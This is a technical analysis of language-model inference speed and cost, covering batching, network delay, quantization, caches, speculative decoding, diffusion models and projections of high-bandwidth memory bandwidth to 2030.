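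Erdil finds that running at top speed with full batches takes about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest setting. For the 70-billion-parameter example, with a batch of about 300 and chips rented at $2 an hour, that raises the cost from 8 cents per million tokens to about 20. These figures assume that the provider has enough customers to fill the batches, that the customers' caches are negligible and that the chips reach their rated speeds. If any of these assumptions fails, the cost rises much faster.

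Erdil then computes the lowest cost at each speed for Llama 3 8B and 70B by trying many combinations of batch size and chip count under a limit on total demand. In 2024 the fastest provider using ordinary GPUs sold Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents. Erdil judges that both speeds were within roughly a factor of two of the maximum the cost model predicts, and that the prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

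### An older and more optimistic estimate

Erdil wanted partly to explain why services were so much slower than a 2022 estimate by Steinhardt suggested they could be. Steinhardt argued that splitting a matrix multiplication in two along each of its three dimensions gives eight smaller jobs, each with an eighth of the arithmetic. The total data traffic only doubles, so even when traffic is the bottleneck, eight times as many chips can finish the job four times as fast. Speed would therefore quadruple each time the operator accepted half the utilization.

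In the estimate, a cluster of A100s, Nvidia chips from 2020, could do one of these multiplications in about 1.2 microseconds at full utilization. Allowing for lower utilization and about 1.5 microseconds of delay raised this to 4 or 5 microseconds. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, needs 160 such steps in a row, so a pass would take about 0.7 ms, equivalent to 1,400 tokens per second. The model's width doesn't affect the estimated time because more chips can always share the wider matrices. At typical widths, the cluster would need 512 to 2,048 chips.

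The 2022 estimate treated network delay as a small constant. By Erdil's formula, 512 H100 chips running Llama 3 70B would spend about 14 ms per token exchanging data and less than 0.1 ms reading weights, making them far slower than 26 chips. Erdil notes that a network that large would use a tree layout instead of rings, which would shorten the delays, so 14 ms is too high. Still, nobody serves a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs to make it faster. The 2022 figure is best read as the speed available if exchanges between hundreds of chips took hardly longer than exchanges between two.

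### Testing the limits against GPU results from 2026

One of the fastest published GPU results comes from the company Kog, which reports 3,000 tokens per second on eight AMD MI300X chips and 2,100 on eight Nvidia H200s, both with a batch size of one and no speculative decoding. Its model, Laneformer 2B, has 2.3 billion 16-bit weights and only 15 layers.

The table compares these results with the two equations, using rated bandwidths of 5.3 TB per second for the MI300X and 4.8 for the H200. The last row shows the smallest batch in SemiAnalysis's GB200 test of Kimi models, assuming that the run used the whole rack.

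| System | Model | Batch | Measured (tokens/s per user) | LIMINAL's equation | Erdil's simple equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MI300X | 2.3 billion weights, 15 layers | 1 | 3,000 | 8,500 | 3,050 |
| 8 H200 | 2.3 billion weights, 15 layers | 1 | 2,100 | 7,800 | 2,950 |
| GB200 rack | 1 trillion weights, 61 layers | about 27 | 141 | 1,500 | 250 |

Erdil's equation comes much closer to the measurements. For Kimi on the full rack, it gives 3.7 ms of exchange delay per token, against 0.27 ms in LIMINAL and the 5 ms of fixed delay that Epoch AI fitted to measurements. This doesn't prove that Erdil has the right mechanism, because the rack has switches instead of rings, and part of the measured delay comes from software, which neither equation includes. Kog also changed its model so that chips keep working while they exchange results, and use those results a few steps later. Erdil's equation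 doesn't allow for this overlap, so the near-perfect match in the first row is partly luck.

Kog's speed is also a poor guide to how fast a large model could run on the same chips. Each of Laneformer's 15 layers takes about 22 microseconds. If each of Llama 405B's 126 layers took the same time, that model would take 2.8 ms per token and reach about 360 tokens per second, but its layers are about ten times as large. Laneformer is also weak by current standards, solving 45% of the problems on HumanEval+, a basic programming test.

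Kejzman, Hack and colleagues (2026), in *430 tokens per second*, report more than 430 tokens per second for the trillion-parameter models Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 on the cloud service Crusoe. A chart in their post shows Crusoe as the fastest provider, at 449. Crusoe is a public service, so its batch size may be greater than one. The figure also includes speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass. If each pass yielded three tokens on average, it took about 7 ms. Even with speculative decoding, the service reached only about a sixth of Sankaralingam's limit of 2,600 tokens per second for Kimi K2, which assumes one token per pass.

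Better engineering could probably close much of the remaining gap. AMD's *Optimizing ATOM and vLLM-ATOM for High-Interactivity Inference* explains that a server working for one user has too little useful work in each step to hide fixed delays, such as the time needed to start the small programs that run on the chip. Varadarajan, of the company Wafer, reports using better software to raise the speed of a single DeepSeek V3.2 request on AMD chips from 38.5 to 200.8 tokens per second. The new speed is well above the 52 tokens per second that LIMINAL's first version gave for eight chips and well below the revised 522, although the hardware differs.

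Changes to the model can also hide some of the network delay. *FarSkip-Collectives* rearranges mixture-of-experts layers so that the exchange after the attention step runs while the chips compute the experts. The exchange then adds to the time per token only by the amount it outlasts that computation.

Such improvements would make faster memory more valuable. With Epoch AI's fixed delay of 5 ms, doubling memory bandwidth speeds up Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack with 100 users by only 21%. If engineers first cut the delay to 1 ms, each user would get 270 tokens per second, and doubling the bandwidth would then raise that by 57%, to about 425.

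## Allowing for software that reads less memory per token

Developers can speed up decode on the same chips by having the model read fewer bytes for each token. A forecast based only on memory bandwidth misses this effect, which can be larger than that of a new generation of memory. With a term for tokens per pass, the earlier formula for a memory-bound server becomes:

per-user speed = tokens per pass ÷ time per pass

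time per pass = fixed delay + (weights read × bytes per weight + B × cache bytes read per request) ÷ effective bandwidth

Each of the main methods changes one term.

| Method | Term it changes | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Bytes per weight | Wherever weights are most of the traffic |
| Mixture of experts | Weights read | Small batches |
| Compressed or sparse attention | Cache bytes read per request | Long contexts, many users |
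| Speculative decoding, multi-token prediction | Tokens per pass | Servers with idle arithmetic units |
| Diffusion | Tokens per pass | Very few users per chip |

### Fewer bits per weight

Reducing a model's precision from 16 bits to 8 hardly affects its quality, and reducing it to 4 lowers its scores by about a point on most tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares the same models at different precisions. At 8 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model matched its 16-bit original on the average of seven benchmarks. NVIDIA's 4-bit format lowered that model's average by 1.1 points and the 375-billion-parameter model's by 0.6.

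The loss in the larger model came from rounding the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs. When the developers kept the weights at 4 bits but used 8 or 16 bits for activations, the loss disappeared. All these versions save the same amount of memory, and 4-bit activations only make the arithmetic faster. An operator whose servers are limited by memory speed can therefore use 8-bit or 16-bit activations and still read the weights at 4 bits, with no measured loss.

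Large models seem to tolerate 4-bit precision better than small ones. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 95.4 to 94.2 on a mathematics test and from 69.7 to 69.2 on graduate-level science questions, and it didn't fall on a harder mathematics competition. These tests may understate the loss of accuracy for agents. *ReSET* (2026) warns that small errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, and *K2-Horizon* notes that its short-context benchmarks don't establish accuracy at the longest contexts.

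Forecasters shouldn't count the gain from using fewer bits twice. Epoch AI already assumes 4 bits in its estimate for Kimi K2.6, and DeepSeek trained the experts of its V4 models for 4 bits. Halving again to 2 bits would at most double the speed, and would probably reduce quality more than the step to 4 bits did.

### More experts, with fewer active

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. At half a byte per weight, a server handling one request reads about 25 GB of weights per token instead of all 800 GB. This 33-fold saving overstates the benefit, since a dense model of the same quality would need far fewer than 1.6 trillion weights. The saving also disappears when the server is busy.

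Better training helps busy servers too, because it lets a smaller model do the same work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the newer model's base version, with 552 billion parameters, is comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. Using the smaller model cuts the weights a busy server must read to about a third.

V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, not counted in the 552 billion. The text itself determines which entries the model needs, so the server can fetch them from ordinary main memory ahead of time. A forecaster who included these parameters in the total would overestimate HBM traffic.

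### Smaller caches

In the original attention design, every head stores its own key and value for each token. Llama 3 and many other models use grouped-query attention instead, in which several heads share one key and one value. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced and Kimi K2.6 also uses, stores a single compressed vector per layer for all heads.

For Kimi K2.6, including the position numbers that Epoch AI's count leaves out, the cache takes up:

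(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 1 byte = 35,136 bytes per token

The next table compares this with other designs for a model with the same 61 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each.

| Attention design | Numbers per layer | Bytes per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 64 heads | 16,384 | 999,424 | 128 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | 124,928 | 16 GB |
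| Multi-head latent | 576 | 35,136 | 4.5 GB |

To avoid rebuilding every head's keys and values at each step, the server folds that calculation into other weight matrices and compares tokens in compressed form. Epoch AI estimates that compressing this way roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention, which is usually worthwhile when the arithmetic units are idle.

Newer models also store fewer cache entries. DeepSeek-V4 merges the entries of neighboring tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and then read only the entries that look most relevant, while others merge many more and read all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is 10% the size of its predecessor V3.2's and about 2% the size of a 16-bit cache in a common grouped-query design.

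V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing cache entries between layers and storing most of them at 4 bits. Its cache takes up 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of that of DeepSeek's first model. (The count leaves out a small cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the context.)

Suppose a GB200 rack serves Kimi K2.6 to 1,000 users with 128,000 tokens of context each. The caches take up 4.5 TB and the weights 0.5 TB. With Epoch AI's corrections of 30% bandwidth efficiency and a 5 ms delay, each user gets about 29 tokens per second. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise this to 51. Cutting the cache to 890 bytes per token would raise it to about 117 on the existing hardware, provided that the arithmetic for attention shrank as well. It does in DeepSeek's design, where going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context increases V4.1-Flash's arithmetic per token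 by only a quarter.

The loss of quality from these caches is hard to isolate. DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit storage marginal, and V4.1-Flash scores higher than V4-Flash overall. But V4.1-Flash is also larger and was trained on more data, which could hide a loss from the smaller cache.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then adds one token of its own. The acceptance rule compares the probabilities that the two models gave each token and preserves the large model's output distribution, so the method does not reduce quality. In multi-token prediction, the developer trains an extra module of the large model to predict further ahead, and this module can write the draft.

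Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, provided it accepted the ones before. Every pass yields at least one token, the large model's own. It yields a second if the first drafted token survives, which has probability a, and a third if the first two survive, which has probability a². For a draft of k tokens:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

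With an acceptance rate of a = 0.8, a draft of four tokens gives 3.36 tokens per pass, a draft of eight gives 4.33, and an endless draft would give 5. With a = 0.6, a draft of four gives 2.31. *The economics of speculative decoding* calls a constant acceptance rate the optimistic case, because acceptance is usually lower for later tokens in the draft.

The number of drafted tokens accepted also depends on the text. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a drafting method from DeepSeek on several small open models. With seven drafted tokens, Qwen3-14B produced 4.9 to 6.2 tokens per pass on mathematics and 5.0 to 5.4 on code, but only 3.1 to 3.7 in ordinary chat. Coding agents should therefore gain more from drafting than chatbots.

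The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens produced per pass, because drafting takes time and checking several tokens can take longer than producing one. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations make decode about 3 times faster at a given batch size. Total throughput increases only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because drafting doesn't speed up prefill. If the two phases ran one after the other, those figures would imply that the server spends about 56% to 75% of its time on decode without drafting.

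The gain from speculative decoding depends on spare arithmetic capacity. Checking four drafted tokens takes five tokens' worth of arithmetic, which adds no time while memory is the limit. Once arithmetic is the limit, the pass takes five times as long but yields only 3.36 tokens at an acceptance rate of a = 0.8, so throughput falls by a third. Speculation also lowers the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit.

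DeepSeek had drafted only one token at a time in its own service, because fixed drafts of three or five reduced total throughput when many users were active. DSpark instead estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and checks fewer of them as the load rises. On live traffic, it generated each user's answers 57% to 85% faster than one-token drafting did at the same total throughput.

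Compressed caches also use some of the spare capacity. *The economics of speculative decoding* calculates that multi-head latent attention already does about 240 operations per byte in ordinary decode, just below a B200's balance point of 281 for 16-bit arithmetic. Checking even one drafted token then makes the attention step compute-bound. With 8-bit attention, as Epoch AI assumes, the step would become compute-bound at about three tokens per pass.

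### Why mixtures of experts gain less

A dense model reads the same weights whether it checks one token or five. In a mixture-of-experts model, each drafted token can need additional experts, and the server reads their weights even if the large model then rejects the token.

Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, measured how the number of experts used in a pass grows with the number of drafted tokens. They tested a 30-billion-parameter coding model serving one request, where each token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. A pass used about 12 different experts per layer with one drafted token and about 30 with ten. They then calculated the best possible draft lengths for known answers to mathematics questions. The speedup leveled off at about 2.34 times, with drafts averaging 2.8 tokens, even when the method could draft up to 12.

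Neighboring tokens share experts more often than chance would predict. Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that 36% to 49% of a token's experts were also used for the previous token, compared with 6% to 13% under random routing. But in short passes, common programs for running models locally process each token's experts separately and don't exploit the overlap. In one such program on an Apple computer, plain decoding was faster than speculative decoding on 33 of 37 prompts. Lan modified the programs to read each shared expert only once, but the modified code moved data more slowly, so the change increased speed only once a pass reached 5 to 8 tokens, or not at all.

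On large servers, the penalty is smaller. For one user of Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 rack, with three drafted tokens, a = 0.8 and random routing, a pass yields 2.95 tokens but reads about 45 GB of weights instead of 16 GB. If reading were the only delay, the user would gain 4%. With Epoch AI's fixed delay of 5 ms per pass, generation is about 2.9 times as fast, because the delay is spread over almost three tokens. This estimate ignores drafting time and assumes that the fixed delay stays the same. With a few hundred users, drafted tokens need hardly any additional experts. Speculation therefore works best on a server that is busy enough to be reading most experts but still has spare computing capacity.

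### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of random tokens and revises them all together over several passes. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that Google DeepMind made by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary mixture of experts with 25 billion parameters. The retrained model generates each block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass.

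On one H100 with a single user, DiffusionGemma's pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as much chip time as a one-token pass of the original Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma generates 1,479 tokens per second, compared with 204 for Gemma 4 and 303 for Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction. It loses its advantage in total throughput at around 32 simultaneous requests, although the developers hadn't yet tuned the software for larger batches.

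Batching helps diffusion models so little because much of their arithmetic is redundant. *FOCUS* (2026) measured another diffusion model that processed 32 tokens per pass and finalized only 2 to 4 of them, so about 90% of its arithmetic was redundant. With a small batch, the extra work uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, but a large batch already keeps them busy.

DiffusionGemma also gives worse answers, especially on hard problems.

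| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 77.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 88.3 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer-service agent) | 71.5 | 85.5 |

In these tests, both models write out their reasoning before answering. A fairer speed comparison lets Gemma 4 skip that step. Across the seven benchmarks for which the developers counted tokens, Gemma 4 without reasoning averages 83.9 points and uses 1,816 tokens, which take 6.0 seconds with multi-token prediction. DiffusionGemma with reasoning averages 80.8 points and uses 4,001 tokens, which take 2.7 seconds. DiffusionGemma is therefore about 2.2 times faster at roughly similar quality, rather than 4.9 times faster.

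The loss may not be inherent to the method. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, scored 91.7 on the AIME test at about 600 tokens per second, but its size and hardware aren't public.

### Where the savings go

Users see less of these gains than the efficiency figures suggest, because developers use much of the saved memory to run more capable models. V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of V4-Flash's cache per token but has 552 billion parameters instead of 284 billion. At half a byte per weight, the additional weights take up 134 GB. The newer model therefore needs more memory in total unless a server holds more than about 50 million tokens of context, such as 50 users with a million tokens each.

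Contexts are also growing. *DeepSeek-V4* presents its smaller cache as a way to offer million-token contexts routinely and let models reason for longer. If the cache needs a tenth as many bytes per token but users keep ten times as much text in it, the server holds as many bytes per request as before.

Longer reasoning has the same effect on waiting time. On the seven benchmarks above, turning on reasoning raises Gemma 4's average score from 83.9 to 89.3 and the number of tokens from 1,816 to 7,207. At 303 tokens per second, the wait grows from 6 seconds to 24, so a fourfold speedup would only bring it back to 6.

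Operators can also use the savings to serve more people. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10 times a year, while the capacity to produce them at a fixed model size grows 3.4 times. It notes that cheaper tokens increase demand by making new uses affordable. A provider short of chips may therefore prefer larger batches to faster answers.

A forecast of the speed users will see needs a term for this growth:

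change in speed = change in bandwidth × software gain at fixed model size ÷ growth in bytes read per token from larger models and contexts

If bandwidth doubles and software cuts the bytes read per token to a third, the same model could run up to six times as fast. But Kimi K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2. If the model also grew by that factor, a single user with a short context would get at most 1.8 times the speed, and fixed delays would reduce that further.

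## Projecting the speed of high-bandwidth memory

The estimates so far have used existing chips. A forecast for 2030 also needs a projection of memory bandwidth. HBM has become faster at a fairly steady rate since 2013, but the gains came from a different source each time, and some of those sources are running out.

### What determines the speed of a stack

Two multiplications give the main figures for a stack:

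stack bandwidth = data pins × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

stack capacity = DRAM layers × capacity per layer

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins. The standard sets a rate of 8 gigabits per second for each pin, which gives the stack a bandwidth of 2,048 GB per second. A stack of twelve 3 GB layers holds 36 GB. The layers share the pins, so adding layers increases capacity but barely increases bandwidth.

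Processor makers don't always run the pins at the standard rate. NVIDIA now lists 288 GB and 19.2 TB per second for a Rubin processor, which has eight stacks. Each stack therefore delivers 2.4 TB per second, or 9.4 gigabits per pin. (The 22 TB per second given for Rubin earlier was a target that Nvidia has since lowered.)

| Memory | Year | Pins | Gigabits/s per pin | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Capacity | Status |
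|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 GB | Shipped |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 GB | Shipped |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 GB | Shipped |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 GB | Shipped |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 GB | Shipped |
| HBM4 | 2025 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 64 GB | Standard |
| HBM4 in Rubin | 2026 | 2,048 | 9.4 | 2,400 | 36 GB | Shipped |
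| HBM4 with 16 layers | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 or more | over 2,000 | 48 GB | Sampled |
| HBM4E | 2027 | 2,048 | up to 16 | up to 4,096 | 64 GB | Planned |
| HBM5 | 2028–2030 | 4,096 | 8 | 4,096 | 80 GB | Planned |

The figures up to the HBM4 standard come from Ma and Patterson. They are the maximum for each generation, so many products ran slower. The 16-layer part is from SK hynix. The HBM4E bandwidth assumes 16 gigabits per second per pin. Memory makers and interface designers already offer that rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E*.

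The HBM5 row follows a long-range roadmap reported by Wccftech, but other announcements point to different speeds. Samsung aims to double the performance of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware takes that to mean about 4 TB per second in 2028 or 2029, which is double the HBM4 standard but no faster than the best HBM4E interfaces. Doubling the speed of those interfaces would give 8 TB per second. A chart that Samsung presented in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a chip industry conference, went slightly above 6 TB per second, according to the live notes in ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Until there is a standard, a reasonable forecast for HBM5 is a range from 4 to 8 TB per second.

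### Growth in bandwidth and in arithmetic

Bandwidth per stack grew about 19-fold in 13 years, or 25% a year, from the first HBM to the stacks in Rubin. Total bandwidth per processor has grown faster recently because processors also gained stacks.

| Processor | Year | Processor dies | Stacks | TB/s per stack | TB/s in total | TB/s per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 5 | 0.67 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
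| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 8 | 4 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 9.6 |

Total bandwidth rose 5.7-fold in four years, or 55% a year. From H100 to B200, Nvidia got much of the gain by putting a second processor die in the package, which made room for three more stacks. From B200 to Rubin, most of the gain came from doubling the number of pins per stack. Bandwidth per processor die grew only 30% a year. That rate is a better guide for anyone interested in cost, since a package with twice as many dies also costs more to make.

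Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. The 80-fold and 17-fold gains that Ma and Patterson found for Nvidia chips come to 55% a year for arithmetic and 33% for bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a slide from the memory maker Micron put growth every two years at about 3 times for arithmetic and under 2 times for HBM bandwidth. The speaker, Raghu Sreeramaneni, gave a slightly higher figure for HBM, "more like 2x every two years", according to Fireside Alpha's *Hot Chips ‘26* (2026). Slides from the conference Future of Memory and Storage (2025) assume that arithmetic speed grows 2.7 times every two years.

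The next table converts these rates to growth over two years and compares them with the step from Blackwell, the B200's generation, to Rubin.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Arithmetic per byte of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, 2012–2022 (64-bit) | 2.4× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| Micron's estimate, 2026 | 3× | under 2× | over 1.5× |
| Blackwell to Rubin, 4-bit | 3.5× | 2.4× | 1.5× |
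| Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit | 1.8× | 2.4× | 0.7× |

From Blackwell to Rubin, bandwidth and 4-bit arithmetic speed both grew faster than Micron's trend, but the gap between them widened by about as much as Micron's figures imply. The balance point at 4 bits rose from 1,250 operations per byte to about 1,820. At 16 bits it fell from about 280 to 210, because Nvidia used most of the new circuits for shorter numbers. Memory will therefore limit Rubin more than Blackwell on 4-bit models, but less on 16-bit models.

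The table uses Rubin's dense arithmetic rates. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* also gives a fivefold gain for 4-bit inference, but that figure uses the sparse rate.

### Limits on the height of a stack

A memory stack can't be taller than the processor beside it, because a single cold plate has to touch both. Processor wafers are 775 microns thick, and JEDEC, the industry's standards body, raised the height limit for HBM4 stacks from 720 microns to 775. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) describes how manufacturers grind down both the processor and the stacks to expose bare silicon before attaching the plate.

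A 16-layer stack has 17 dies, including the base die, so each gets 46 microns on average, including the gap above it. Fitting 20 layers in the same height would reduce the average to 37 microns. Thinner dies warp and break more easily, and each extra layer adds a bonding step that can ruin the whole stack. Patel and colleagues estimate the yield of a stack by multiplying the yields of its bonding steps. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of 8-layer stacks work, 85% of 16-layer stacks and 82% of 20-layer stacks. They consider this estimate too optimistic for tall stacks, because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over many.

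Hybrid bonding would save some of the height. It joins the copper contacts of neighboring dies directly, without solder bumps, which removes the gap between them. Memory makers have postponed it repeatedly. Samsung committed to it for HBM4 in May 2025, but the higher JEDEC limit made it less urgent, and SK hynix's Jaesik Lee said at Hot Chips that it wouldn't be ready for HBM4E either, which leaves HBM5 at the earliest. SK hynix has built and verified a 12-die stack with hybrid bonding but hasn't disclosed how many of its stacks work, according to Zafar. The industry is discussing a height limit of 825 to 900 microns for 20-layer stacks, which could delay hybrid bonding again.

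These delays matter more for capacity than for speed, since extra layers don't add pins. They still affect speed indirectly, because hybrid-bonded stacks conduct heat better.

### Heat and chip edge

The hottest part of a stack is the base die, which holds the circuits that exchange data with the processor. The cold plate is on top, so heat from the base die has to pass through every layer of DRAM, which works poorly when hot. Thinner dies make the heat harder to remove, because oxide, a poor conductor of heat, then makes up a larger share of the stack. According to SK hynix, the thermal burden has grown 2.2-fold over recent generations. Samsung expects the power density of the base die's interface to rise from 0.5 watts per square millimeter in HBM4E to more than 2 in HBM5.

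Both companies plan to build a path into the stack to carry heat out. Samsung says its heat path block lowers the peak temperature by more than 35%, and SK hynix says its version, iHBM, cuts thermal resistance by more than 30%. Neither will help soon. Lee said that SK hynix can't add iHBM to generations already in design, and NewKerala's *SK hynix iHBM Cuts Thermal Resistance 30% to Solve AI Memory Overheating* (2026) reports that iHBM will first appear in HBM5, around 2029 or 2030.

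Faster memory also uses more power. Ma and Patterson estimate 40 watts for an HBM4 stack that delivers 1.6 TB per second, and the roadmap reported by Wccftech lists 100 watts for an HBM5 stack that delivers 4 TB per second. Both come to about 25 watts per TB per second, so on these figures the newer memory would be no more efficient. Samsung is aiming for 20% more performance per watt than HBM4E. Even if it succeeds, doubling the bandwidth would raise a stack's power by two thirds.

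The space along the processor's edge is the other physical limit on bandwidth. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that memory makers can fairly easily move more data between the DRAM layers and the base die by adding vertical connections. Moving more data from the base die to the processor is harder, because that interface already takes up more of the base die than anything else. HBM4 has twice as many data pins as HBM2E, but according to ServeTheHome the stack has grown only from 10 by 11 mm to about 12.4 by 11 mm. Doubling the pins again for HBM5 would require either packing them about twice as densely or making the stack much wider, and fewer of the wider stacks would fit along the edge.

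Samsung proposes to replace the present interface with a smaller one on a custom base die. Packages can also grow to hold more stacks. Nvidia's plan for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, had four processor dies and 16 stacks, and the chip manufacturer TSMC expects packages with 20 to 24 stacks by the end of the decade. Stacking the memory directly on the processor would avoid having to connect it through the processor's edge, but this is a different technology with its own heat problem.

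It isn't clear how many more layers HBM stacks can have. Micron regards 16 layers as feasible but sees many unsolved problems at 20, including heat, mechanical strength and yield, according to a Chinese report from Hot Chips, 许's *HBM走向定制化与三维堆叠，三星、英伟达、美光各亮路线图*. HBM failures already interrupt training. Micron's speaker cited a paper by Meta that attributed about 17% of the unexpected interruptions during Llama 3's training to HBM.

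### Density and price

DRAM dies are also getting denser more slowly. Ma and Patterson note that capacity per die used to quadruple every three to six years, but that quadrupling from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten years, which is growth of less than 15% a year. HBM makers have relied on taller stacks to increase capacity faster than this, which is why the height limit matters.

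HBM has become more expensive, while most computer parts get cheaper over time. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price per gigabyte of DDR4, an ordinary kind of DRAM, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

Part of the reason is that HBM uses more silicon. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, which are blocks of memory that can work in parallel, while a DDR5 die has 32. The extra banks need more wiring and power lines. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) reports that HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity and sells for about five times the price per bit. Sreeramaneni said the difference in area was "definitely not getting better" with newer parts.

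The shortage of 2026 has pushed prices up much further. The research firm Bernstein, in a warning linked in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* (2025), warned of HBM4 tripling in price to $53 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory for one Rubin processor costs about $15,000, and 1 TB would cost about $54,000. Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary DRAM to keep diverging after the shortage ends. If they are right, a forecaster who projects falling costs per token has to find savings other than cheaper memory.

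### How earlier roadmaps turned out

Nvidia's Rubin shows how much an official bandwidth figure can change within two years. When Nvidia announced Rubin in March 2025, it planned for 13 TB per second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. By January 2026 it had raised the target to about 22 TB per second to stay ahead of a competing AMD chip, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026). The company then lowered the target, as Amir (2026) reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

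| Rubin specification | Bandwidth per processor | Compared with the current figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 32% too low |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 15% too high |
| November 2026 | 19.2 TB/s | |

The announced capacity stayed at 288 GB. The bandwidth cut was larger for a smaller system with eight Rubin processors. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that this system's total bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB per second, or about 16 per processor, so the name of the chip is not enough to determine its memory speed.

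Rubin Ultra may change more. In 2025 Patel and colleagues listed it with 1,024 GB of HBM4E. By August 2026 Nvidia was testing versions with as little as 192 GB and with the older HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Nvidia may still ship the larger version, but the tests show that a shortage can undo a technically sound plan.

The memory in products also runs slower than the fastest of its generation, by a fairly constant margin. The H100's stacks ran at 82% of the HBM3 maximum and the B200's at 80% of the HBM3E maximum. For HBM4, Samsung has announced up to 11 gigabits per second per pin, according to TweakTown's *Samsung should be first with HBM4*. That would be 2.8 TB per second per stack, and Rubin's stacks run at 85% of that. Three products are a small sample, but they support estimating a product's memory speed as about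 0.82 times the memory maker's top speed.

Dates are harder to correct for. The standards for HBM, HBM2, HBM3 and HBM4 appeared in 2013, 2016, 2022 and 2025, an average of four years apart, and Rubin came about a year after the HBM4 standard. At that pace, the HBM5 standard would arrive in 2029 and the first processors using it in 2030. Some announcements give dates of 2028 and 2029, which would require the industry to move faster than it usually has.

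### A projection to 2030

The projection applies these corrections in four steps:

1. Choose the newest memory generation likely to be in large-scale production that year.
2. Multiply the top announced bandwidth per stack by 0.82.
3. Multiply by the number of stacks in the package.
4. Compare the result with past growth and with the power the memory would use.

In the low case, HBM5 is late, and shortages and packaging problems keep processors at eight stacks of HBM4E. The middle case also uses HBM4E, but with 16 stacks, the number once planned for Rubin Ultra. In the high case, HBM5 arrives on time with a top speed of 6 TB per second, and packages hold 20 stacks.

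| Case | Stacks | TB/s per stack | TB/s per processor | Growth per year from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 2026 | 8 | 2.4 | 19.2 | |
| Low, 2030 | 8 | 3.4 | 27 | 9% |
| Middle, 2030 | 16 | 3.4 | 54 | 29% |
| High, 2030 | 20 | 4.9 | 98 | 50% |

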